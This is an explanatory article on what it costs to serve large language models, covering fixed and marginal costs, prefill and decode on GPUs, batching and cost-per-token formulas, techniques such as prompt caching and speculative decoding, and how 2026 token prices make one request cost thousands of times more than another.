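# What it costs to serve AI models, and who pays

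## Why an answer costs something each time

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Serving a model means running it for users, and every answer takes time on expensive machines. Most other software costs its maker almost nothing when one more person uses it, and much of the argument over whether AI companies can make money starts from that difference.

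Writing a word processor takes a large team and a lot of money, but copying it takes neither. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a 2001 survey, the economist Hal Varian called this pattern of high upfront costs and free copies the "baseline case" for information goods. *Bundling Information Goods*, by Bakos and Brynjolfsson, also starts from the fact that a digital copy is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to make and send. Varian notes that when Sun entered the market for office software against Microsoft, it set the price of its StarOffice package at zero. Sun had to pay for the development, but a million extra users added very little to its costs.

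When someone asks an AI model a question, the provider's machines compute a new reply, taking into account any earlier conversation. The text of that reply can be copied as freely as any other, but few people want the answer to somebody else's question, so they need a new computation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, contrasts AI output, which uses up computation each time a buyer gets an answer, with e-books and software licences, which a buyer can share or resell.

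Providers can avoid repeating some of the work. Many requests to a model open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its customer-service bot. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stores the intermediate results for that opening and reuses them, charging customers up to 95% less for the reused portion. In one of its examples, ten requests share an opening. The customer pays 1.25 times the normal rate for the opening in the first request, when OpenAI saves the results, and 0.1 times the rate in each of the other nine, for a total of 2.15 times instead of ten. OpenAI's machines still have to process whatever is new in each request and write each reply.

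### Models and the machines that run them

Models handle text in *tokens*, units that average a little less than an English word. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress and the public, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". A 300-word reply is roughly 400 tokens. Each token takes a certain amount of computing, and AI firms often set their prices by the token.

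A model's *weights* store what it has learned as a very long list of numbers, also loosely called parameters. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for any one token, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). *Training* is the computation that sets the weights, which the developer does before release. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. An ordinary chat doesn't change the weights, so the developer doesn't pay for training again when someone asks a question, but somebody pays for inference every time.

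Most models run on *GPUs*, processors that do many calculations at once. People often use the word loosely for AI chips in general, including Google's TPU. A model needs so much hardware partly because the machines must keep its weights in fast memory beside the processors. Matsuoka puts the requirement for a model like GLM-5.2 at about 750 gigabytes, or one byte per weight. The H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that is still widely used, holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes about ten of them to hold the model. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses two bytes per weight in its cost model, which doubles the memory needed. To write an answer, the machines spend time on arithmetic, fetching weights from memory and passing data between chips, the main components of the calculation in Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*.

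Paying for ten GPUs that sit idle between questions would not make sense for a single user, so providers run many users' requests on the same machines together. The cost of one answer is therefore the cost of a share of a machine's time.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its day. Its maker usually keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests and get replies. Models offered this way are *closed*. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable machines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fuller test, which also requires the developer to describe the model's design completely and supply code that runs it. "Open source", in USCC's usage, also covers the training data. The weights are what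 matter for who pays, because anyone who has them can produce answers without access to the developer's machines.

### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Economists sort costs by whether they grow with output. A *fixed cost* stays the same however many answers the model gives, and developing the model is the obvious case. The *marginal cost* is the extra cost of producing one more answer. The *average cost* is everything spent divided by the number of answers:

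average cost = (development cost ÷ number of answers) + serving cost per answer

Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and $0.002 per answer to serve. Both figures are round numbers for illustration.

| Answers served | Development cost, per answer | Serving cost, per answer | Average cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.100 | $0.002 | $0.102 | $102 million |
| 10 billion | $0.010 | $0.002 | $0.012 | $120 million |
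| 100 billion | $0.001 | $0.002 | $0.003 | $300 million |
| 1 trillion | $0.0001 | $0.002 | $0.0021 | $2.1 billion |

At a billion answers, development makes up nearly all of the average cost, so a company that looked only at the fifth of a cent it spends on serving would badly underestimate what each answer costs. At a hundred billion, serving makes up two-thirds of the average. The average keeps falling as use grows, but never below $0.002, while the total keeps rising. With ordinary software, serving would cost close to nothing, so the total would stay near $100 million at any scale and the average would shrink towards zero.

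Formal economic work such as *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) uses the same structure, a one-time training cost followed by a constant cost for each unit of use. In that paper, the supplier sells above its marginal cost and trains the model only if it expects those margins to repay the training. The $100 million training cost is plausible, though now modest. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Matsuoka's estimate for a frontier training run in 2026 is about $1.5 billion. With that last figure, the formula gives an average cost per answer of $1.502 at a billion answers and $0.017 at a hundred billion. Such estimates vary a lot, and the developers themselves publish little.

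The constant $0.002 is also a simplification. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* explains that the cost of the next answer falls as a provider handles more requests together and keeps its machines busier, until it runs out of machines.

Analysts also disagree about whether serving an answer has a meaningful marginal cost. In January 2025 the analyst Doug O'Laughlin wrote that AI had broken a core assumption of the internet business: "Marginal costs now exist again". Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay from April 2026, rejects this. In a widget factory, it argues, land and machines are fixed costs, while raw material is a marginal cost because each extra widget uses more of it. It argues that an AI company buys chips rather than raw material, and will run them at full capacity once it has them, since electricity costs little by comparison. Matsuoka's assumptions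 support the point about electricity. They imply a full cost of about $2.76 an hour for a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, at 2026 purchase prices, and only about 15 cents of that is electricity.

Stratechery argues that the true cost of an answer is an *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever else the chips could have been doing. Its main example is Microsoft, whose finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came into service over two recent quarters. Microsoft gave many of them to its own products and researchers instead.

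Which account fits depends mostly on the time period. If a machine is idle tonight, one more answer costs a little electricity. If every machine is busy, one more answer displaces other work. A provider that expects to serve twice as many answers next year will need more chips, so over a year or two its spending on chips grows with the number of answers. Most estimates of cost per answer or per token take this longer view and include a share of the chips' price or rent, as the $0.002 above does. Some writers define marginal cost more narrowly. Matsuoka's "marginal cost" leaves out the purchase price of chips already paid for, while "full cost" includes it. A reader comparing two figures has to check which definition each author uses.

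Providers also commit to machines well before they know how many answers they will sell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported on the filing for the public share sale of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The company owes billions of dollars for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. In the example, a provider that committed $200 million to machines for a hundred billion answers but sold only fifty billion would have spent $0.004 to serve each one, twice what it had planned.

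### Cost, price and payment

The cost of producing an answer, the *list price* a provider publishes for it (usually in dollars per million tokens) and the amount a user pays can be very different, though discussions of AI money often confuse them. Take the answer that costs the provider $0.002 to serve, whoever the user is, and suppose the list price for an answer of that length is $0.01. A programmer who buys it through the API at the list price pays $0.01. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan who asks 500 questions in the month pays $0.04 for each answer, while one whose software sends 20,000 requests pays $0.001 for each, half of what it costs to serve. Someone on the free version pays nothing.

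The word "cost" causes part of the confusion, because the provider's price is the customer's cost. When OpenAI's guide gives the "cost" of ten requests that share an opening, it means what the customer pays. The discount does not show how much computing OpenAI saves. Similarly, Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2 matches or beats leading closed models on long coding tasks at roughly one-sixth of the price, but it doesn't necessarily take one-sixth of the computing. A closed model's price may also help cover its development, and its maker can charge extra as long as customers see no good substitute.

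An open-weight model is free to download because its developer has already paid for the training and doesn't charge for the file, but running it still requires servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that free downloads give countries and organisations access to models they could never train, often in smaller versions that fit the servers they have. *From Hype to ROI* explains that a customer of a hosted service pays per token and owns no machines, while an organisation that runs the model itself pays for GPUs by the hour, month after month. Running the model oneself can easily be more expensive, and Matsuoka warns that it saves money only if the machines stay busy. An open-weight model can also be used on another company's machines, in which case that company pays to run them.

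A chatbot that is free to use still takes up machine time with every reply. At a fifth of a cent each, a few hundred million replies a day would cost the provider several hundred thousand dollars. Depending on the product, the money to run a model may come from paying customers, advertisers, investors, a parent company's profits from other businesses, or whoever runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

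## How a machine produces an answer, and what each token costs

A question typed into a chatbot goes through ordinary web software before it reaches a GPU. One program checks the user's account and records usage for billing, and another picks a server with spare capacity. Any large website has similar parts, as mlechner notes in the February 2026 essay *The Economics of LLM Inference*. The costs specific to AI begin when the server splits the text into tokens and passes them to a scheduler, a program that groups requests from many users and sends them to the GPUs together.

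### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80. To process a token, the GPU turns it into a list of numbers and passes the list through the layers in order, multiplying it by the weights in each. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so each token needs about 140 billion operations.

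Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens, which is how the model connects "it" with a noun three sentences back. To do this, the GPU needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its *key* and its *value*. These don't change, so the GPU computes them once and stores them in the *KV cache*. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 0.33 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

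In *prefill*, the GPU reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the GPU can process all its tokens together, reading each layer's weights from memory once and applying them to every token. This fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the reply. In *decode*, the GPU generates the rest of the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For each token, it goes through all the layers again, reading the weights and the conversation's cache, and adds the new token's key and value to the cache.

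Decoding is slow because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. An H100 can do about two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. At one byte per weight, the weights fill 70 GB, and the H100's memory delivers at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them takes 21 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. The weights can't be kept closer to them because the fast memory on the chip itself holds only about 50 megabytes.

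During prefill, by contrast, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For a 1,000-token prompt, it takes 70 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 21. This idealised chip reads the prompt in less than a tenth of a second, then needs 21 seconds to write a 1,000-token reply for one user.

Providers charge less for input than for output partly because a GPU is used more fully when it reads a prompt (prefill) than when it generates an answer (decoding). The research institute Epoch AI estimated that prefill uses at least half of a GPU's arithmetic capacity, compared with about 17% when the same chip decodes Llama 3 70B at a practical speed. It concluded that in short conversations an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, which matched OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

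### From machine time to dollars

Rent and speed are enough to work out a cost per token:

cost per million tokens = (GPUs × hourly price × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

The cost per million tokens is the hourly bill times one million, divided by the number of tokens the machines generate in an hour. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) applies the same formula to measurements on real GPUs.

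Suppose a provider rents one H100 at $2 an hour and runs a 70-billion-weight model on it at one byte per weight, or 70 GB in total. The chip reads 3,350 GB per second from memory and, with a single user, must read all 70 GB to produce each token, so it produces about 48 tokens per second. That is about 172,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $11.60 per million tokens.

The weights leave 10 GB of the H100's 80 GB free, enough for the caches of about 30 conversations of 1,000 tokens. With *batching*, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for each of the 30 users. It still has to read each user's cache separately. Each round takes 24 milliseconds to read up to 80 GB, so each user gets 42 tokens per second and the machine writes about 1,260. The cost drops to about $0.44, or nearer $0.41 if the caches are on average half full because the conversations are still growing.

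The 30 conversations use less than a tenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. At one byte per weight, it would take about 300 of them before arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. Memory space runs out long before that, which is why a second GPU can more than pay for itself:

| Machines | Conversations at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
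|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, one user | 1 | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| One GPU, full | 30 | 42 | 1,260 | $0.44 |
| Two GPUs, full | 270 | 42 | 11,400 | $0.10 |

The second GPU doubles the rent, but the pair has 90 GB to spare for caches instead of 10.

This estimate of the provider's cost is far too low. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 sustains only 75% of its advertised memory speed, which would raise the cost from $0.44 to about $0.59. The example also leaves out prefill, the step in which the machine reads the prompts. If each of the 30 users sends a 500-token prompt and gets a 500-token reply, prefill adds roughly 10–20% to the machine's time. The serving software also needs some memory, and longer conversations leave room for fewer users. Two GPUs working on one model have to exchange results, which takes time. Finally, the example assumes that 30 people always have a question waiting, but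 real machines are often partly idle.

Patil measured the effect of batching on a real machine. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on one H100 at a cloud list price of $6.98 an hour, and sent it more and more requests, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | $7.60 |
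| 10 | 0.05 seconds | $0.79 |
| 25 | 0.11 seconds | $0.37 |
| 50 | 0.42 seconds | $0.32 |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | $0.31 |

As the load rises to 25 requests per second, the cost falls twentyfold and hardly anyone would notice the delay. Raising the load from 25 to 100 saves only another 16%, and the wait grows to 2.6 seconds because requests queue. The WiNGPT Team's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same pattern, with each added request saving less than the one before. Patil switched off prompt caching and speculative decoding, two techniques described below, so a well-tuned service should do better at the same load.

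Larger models need far more users to get the full savings from batching. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) applies the formula to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. A million output tokens cost about $21 on a single server with eight H100s, serving sixteen people at 17 tokens per second each, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and different tokens need different weights, so it takes a very large number of users to keep every part of the model busy.

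Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip aimed at small installations, and the eightyfold gap reflects differences in software as well as scale. Their figure for the cluster matches the result of a test in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the developers of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. In that test, a more conventional setup with GPUs in groups of sixteen generated about a fifth as many tokens per server, which comes to roughly $1.40 per million tokens at Yuan and Long's prices. Most of the gap had therefore already closed at sixteen GPUs.

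### Speed against cost

In the idealised example, sharing the GPU among 30 people barely slowed anyone down. Real providers face a harsher trade-off between the speed each user gets and the total output of each GPU. *InferenceX v2*, by Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), who work with SemiAnalysis, compares a large batch to a city bus, which spreads its cost over many passengers but stops often, and a small batch to a race car, which is fast but expensive. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that continuously tests the speed of most AI chips on the market. In one test described in its *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

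SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* expresses the trade-off in dollars. It covers Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rack costs a large cloud company $1.86 per chip per hour to own and run. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and replies about 1,000, and the cost is spread over both prompt and reply tokens.

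| Tokens per second, each user | Requests at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,200 | $0.06 |
| 103 | about 170 | $0.33 |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.70 |

Serving tokens a little over twice as fast costs twelve times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain, because SemiAnalysis warns that its figures count only one of the two groups of chips where separate machines handle prefill and decode. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on one type of Nvidia server and $5.92 on the GB200 rack. None of the four machines with results could reach that speed when the test used long recordings of coding sessions instead.

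Ege Erdil built the most detailed public model of this trade-off for Epoch AI in 2025. Its inputs are the design of a language model (the number of weights, the number of layers, the size of its KV cache) and the abilities of a GPU, here an H100 at $2 an hour. For each possible number of GPUs and batch size, it adds up the time one token takes:

time per token = delays in messages and start-up + the longer of (memory reading time, arithmetic time)

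Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so only the slower one affects the total time. The model also includes the time it takes to send the data itself between GPUs. It then finds the cheapest setup for each speed. For Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight, one efficient setup uses seven GPUs to serve 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens per second. This costs about $0.27 per million tokens, which is $14 an hour divided by 107 × 136 × 3,600 tokens an hour.

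Erdil's main finding is that communication delays between GPUs limit speed. To generate text faster for each user, a provider splits the model's weights across more GPUs, so that each GPU has less to read. But each GPU then has only part of every result, and the GPUs must combine these parts several times in each layer before the next calculation can start. Each exchange takes a minimum time, even for a single byte, and that minimum grows with the number of GPUs involved.

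In a simplified version of the model, one GPU takes 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights of Llama 3 70B, stored at two bytes each. On 26 GPUs, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and exchanging results between GPUs takes 2.6, which gives about 234 tokens per second. On 100 GPUs, reading would take only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges would take 5.8, so the speed would fall to about 160 tokens per second and each token would cost more. Without the exchange delays, according to Erdil, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple the speed.

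SemiAnalysis found the same limit in 2026. On eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, memory speed alone would allow GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. The fastest result with ordinary software was 256. A program called TileRT reached 494 by keeping one large program running on the GPUs instead of launching thousands of small ones, but it uses all eight chips to serve one request at a time. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a B200 costs $1.73 an hour. At TileRT's speed, the formula gives about $7.80 per million tokens for decoding alone.

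Providers charge more for faster answers and less for slower ones. In February 2026, according to mlechner, Anthropic was selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at about 2.5 times the speed for three times the price. OpenAI and Google offer discounts to customers who can wait up to 24 hours, and Patil puts the usual discount at about half. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) argues that economists should treat AI answers as a service with a delivery time, like air travel, rather than as a uniform commodity. Guaranteeing response times raises the cost even at ordinary speeds. When Patil required 99% of requests to get their first token within 0.3 seconds, and later tokens at intervals of no more than 0.05 seconds, the cost rose 13% to 91% above its lowest level, depending on the model.

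Erdil also compared his estimates with what companies charged for hosting open-weight models. In April 2024 the fastest host using Nvidia chips charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and $0.90 for the 70B version. He concluded that mark-ups over the rent of the GPUs appeared to be less than twofold, and that mark-up also has to cover idle machines, staff and the host's other expenses. This is an early sign that competition kept hosts' prices near their costs, but the evidence is thin because it rests on the simplified version of his model and on prices for two models in a young market. It also doesn't cover closed models, whose makers face no rival selling the same product.

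### Four ways to cut the cost

**Prompt caching.** OpenAI saves the KV cache of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins the same way. This matters most for *agents*, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, because each step usually sends the whole history again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recordings of programmers' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

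On a server of eight B300s running 384 sessions at once, 91% of the input was already in the GPUs' memory and another 1.4% in the server's ordinary memory. The GPUs therefore had to process only about 7,000 of the 88,000 tokens in a typical request. The older B200 has less memory, but the model's weights take up the same amount of space, so only half as much cache fits. Even with about half as many sessions, the B200 server had just 73% of the input in GPU memory and fetched nearly 20% from ordinary memory, which is slower. When Quilici and colleagues made a still older chip rely heavily on ordinary memory, the delays became unreasonable.

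A stored cache also helps only if the request reaches the machine that holds it. In one setup with MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, sessions were often sent to a group of GPUs that didn't have their cache. The system reused 29% of the input when it could have reused 96%, and it wrote 40% fewer tokens than a simpler setup.

Prompt caching doesn't reduce the reading that decode requires. Epoch AI calculates the cost of that reading for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model whose cache takes 360 kilobytes per token. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the GPU has to read 36 GB of cache for every token it writes. At $2 an hour for the GPU, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Batching can't reduce this cost, since each user's cache is different. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts the cost to about $1 but requires more arithmetic.

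**Lower-precision weights.** Storing each weight in fewer bits means less to read and leaves more room for caches. In the idealised example, going from one byte to half a byte per weight shrinks the model to 35 GB. One GPU could then hold about 137 conversations, and the cost would drop from $0.44 to $0.10, the same as with two GPUs. Erdil's fuller model gives a smaller gain for Llama 3 70B. He estimates $0.70 per million tokens at two bytes per weight, $0.37 at one byte and $0.23 at half a byte, with somewhat higher speeds at each step. The gain is greatest when the shrunken model fits on one GPU or one server and the original doesn't.

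The actual gains depend on the chip and the model. On an H100, Patil found that switching from a 16-bit number format to an 8-bit one raised peak output by 31% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 69% and 74% for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. On the older A100, which has no circuits for that 8-bit format, the switch made the Llama model slower.

Accuracy sets the other limit, because rounding the weights changes the model's answers. *The Price of Precision* (2026) found that the parts of a small model most sensitive to rounding when it read a prompt were largely different from those most sensitive when it wrote a reply. The two sensitivity rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean they were identical. A provider that uses one level of rounding for both stages is therefore likely to lose accuracy or speed in one of them.

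In **speculative decoding**, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model accepts or rejects the guesses in order, by a rule that gives the final text the same probabilities as if it had written the text alone. At the first rejection, it adds its own token and discards the remaining guesses. The large model can therefore produce several tokens each time it reads its weights.

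Erdil found that large Llama models accepted 70% to 90% of the guesses of smaller ones. At an 80% acceptance rate, four guesses give an average of about three tokens per pass and eight give just over four, but the average never exceeds five. In his model, speculative decoding takes Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second at about the same cost, $0.51 per million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while its cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33. The benefit is therefore mostly speed, though a provider can save money instead by returning to the old speed and serving more users at once.

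Every guess takes arithmetic, including those the large model rejects. With small batches the arithmetic units are mostly idle, so the extra work adds almost no delay. Once a batch is large enough to keep them busy, rejected guesses delay other users' tokens, and the technique is no longer worthwhile.

**Separate machines for prefill and decode.** When the same GPUs do both jobs, each new prompt interrupts the replies in progress. Many large providers now send prompts to one group of GPUs for prefill, which passes the finished KV cache over the network to another group that writes the replies. The provider can choose different chips for each group and adjust the size of each group to match demand.

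LMSYS tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. Each eight-GPU server processed 52,300 input tokens per second or wrote 22,300 output tokens per second. LMSYS tested the two stages separately, assuming the other could always keep up. It put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which matches the formula's result for the decode servers alone at $2 per GPU-hour. By the same formula, input costs about $0.085 per million tokens. A request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 400-token reply would cost $0.00017 for the prompt and $0.00008 for the reply, so the $0.20 figure leaves out about two-thirds of the request's cost.

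Splitting prefill and decode between machines helps most when prompts are long compared with replies. In simulations in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), it raised output by up to 82% for agents but by 29% for ordinary chat. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the recommended threshold in Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, is a prompt eight times as long as the reply. Requests from a commercial service in that paper had a median prompt-to-reply ratio of about 70 to 1. Models that reason at length before answering tend to have long replies compared with their prompts, and *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that pairing one prefill machine with one decode machine made serving them worse.

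The results also depend on the chips and their software. Patel and colleagues found that on Nvidia's chips, separate machines produced more tokens per GPU at almost every speed. On AMD's MI355X, they produced more only at low speeds, probably because AMD's software was less mature.

Moving the cache takes time, which mostly delays the first token, and in a long conversation it happens again at every turn. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) therefore tested letting the decode machines process short follow-up messages themselves. In the simulations of *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), using separate machines for prefill and decoding cut the cost of a fleet by 35% to 46% when users could wait half a second for a reply to begin. When the first token had to arrive within a tenth of a second, only GPUs that did both were fast enough.

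## Why one answer costs thousands of times more than another

Every request goes through the same steps of reading and writing, yet one can cost thousands of times as much as another. Providers seldom publish their own costs, so the clearest view of the spread comes from what they charge. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* gave these rates, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
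|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |

Cached input is text that Anthropic processed recently and can reload from a stored KV cache.

A short chat with Sonnet 5.5, with 500 tokens in and 300 out, costs $0.001 for the input and $0.003 for the output, or $0.004 in all. A hard question for Opus 5.5 might have 2,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, most of them spent working through the problem, and costs about $0.21. Now suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 takes in 2 million tokens over the course of a task, 90% of them from the cache, and writes 100,000. The cached input costs $0.36, the new input $1.60 and the output $4.00, which makes $5.96. (Saving new input in the cache costs a quarter more than the normal input rate.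 If the agent saves all of it, the total is $6.36.)

The agent task costs about 1,500 times as much as the short chat, mostly because it uses more tokens. On Sonnet, the agent task would cost $1.58, nearly 400 times as much as the chat. Running it on Fable instead multiplies that cost by 3.8. If the chat ran on Haiku, it would cost $0.0002, and the agent task on Fable would cost about 30,000 times as much.

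The same token counts cost far less on some Chinese models. In June 2026, shipsolo's *AI Coding Model Decision Engine*, a comparison site, listed DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens.

| Request | Claude model | Price on Claude | Same tokens on V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | Sonnet 5.5 | $0.004 | $0.00015 |
| Reasoning answer | Opus 5.5 | $0.21 | $0.003 |
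| Agent task | Fable 5.2 | $5.96 | $0.31 at most |

The last figure is an upper limit because it includes cached tokens at the full input rate. The open-weight GLM-5.2 falls somewhere in between. If Matsuoka's ratio of one-sixth of closed-model prices held for this mix of tokens, the agent task would cost about a dollar. This comparison uses equal token counts, but a weaker model may need more tokens for the same job or fail at it.

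### The size of the model

Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. Some of that difference must come from size, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model, so it is easier to see how size affects cost in open-weight models.

In a *dense* model such as Llama 3 70B, every token passes through every weight. A *mixture-of-experts* model splits the largest blocks of weights in its layers into many smaller blocks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion, its *active parameters*, for any one token. A token therefore takes about 80 billion operations, compared with 140 billion for Llama 3 70B, a model less than a tenth of its size. If all 744 billion parameters were active, a token would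 take about 1.5 trillion operations.

GLM-5.2 still needs memory for all its weights, since the next token could go to any expert. At $2 an hour per H100, the roughly ten GPUs that hold it cost about $20 an hour even when idle, while the one that holds Llama 3 70B costs $2. GLM-5.2 is therefore more expensive to run for a handful of users, but with thousands, its smaller number of active parameters matters more, and it can be cheaper per token than Llama 3 70B, which is a tenth of its size. So a model's size is a poor guide to what its answers cost unless one also knows how many people are using it.

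For dense models, the relationship between size and cost is simpler and steeper. Llama 3.1 405B has about six times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but each token costs thirteen times as much in Epoch AI's cost model. The larger model needs more GPUs, and communication delays between them probably explain why cost rises faster than size.

### Long inputs

Anthropic puts an average web page at 2,500 tokens, a large page of software documentation at 25,000 and a typical research paper PDF at 125,000. Using Sonnet 5.5 to summarize that paper in 300 tokens costs a little over 25 cents, nearly all of it for input. That is about 63 times the cost of the short chat. A second question about the paper adds only about 1.6 cents if it comes before the cache expires, which takes five minutes at the standard rate.

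Much of the input is text the user never sees. Letting Claude operate a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens of tool descriptions to the request. On Sonnet they cost 1.3 cents the first time, three times the price of the whole short chat. Each web search adds a cent, plus the tokens of the results. In Anthropic's sample record, a request with one search used 105 tokens of ordinary input, about 14,500 of cached text and 6,039 of output, which comes to about 9 cents on Sonnet.

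Most current Claude models charge the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. The exception is Haiku 5.5, which charges five times as much for every token in the request, including the output, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 99,000 tokens costs a cent, and one of 101,000 costs five cents.

Anthropic doesn't say why it singles out Haiku. A likely reason is that the model must reread a long conversation's cache for every token it writes, which can cost several dollars per million output tokens. A price of $0.50 is too low to cover that, but $10 or $40 is enough.

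### Output and reasoning

Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on every model in its price list, and Google does the same for its Gemini 4 models. The main reason is that generating output (decode) uses a GPU less fully than processing input (prefill), but that alone accounts for a ratio of only two or three. In LMSYS's test, an output token took about 2.3 times as much machine time as an input token, and Epoch AI estimated a ratio of about three for short conversations.

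Replies also take up memory. At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer keeps its conversation's cache on the GPU for more than three minutes, while reading the prompt takes a second or less. Longer conversations therefore raise the ratio, and five may be reasonable for some of them. But the same ratio is unlikely to be exactly right for both small and large models, and DeepSeek's ratio for V4 Flash is only two, so the uniform five looks more like a pricing convention than a measurement.

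*Reasoning tokens*, which a model writes to work through a problem before its visible answer, count as output. Suppose a reply from Opus 5.5 has 400 visible tokens and 9,600 reasoning tokens. The request would cost 1.6 cents without the reasoning and 13 times as much with it, though the visible reply is the same length. According to *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), customers can no longer switch off that model's reasoning, but many models have an "effort" setting that limits how much they reason.

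### Agents and repeated calls

Because an agent usually resends its whole history with each call, its input adds up quickly. Suppose the history grows by 10,000 tokens per call, half of it written by the model and half returned by tools such as a search or a test run. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the next 20,000, and the twentieth 200,000. In total the agent sends 2.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. That is very nearly the agent task priced above. The table shows what happens on Fable 5.2 when the task takes more calls:

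| Model calls | Input sent in total | New input | Output | Price with caching | Price without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 million | 200,000 | 100,000 | $5.98 | $20.80 |
| 40 | 8.2 million | 400,000 | 200,000 | $12.76 | $73.60 |
| 100 | 50.5 million | 1 million | 500,000 | $37.90 | $424.00 |

Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Five times as many calls would cost 20 times as much without caching, but only about six times as much with it.

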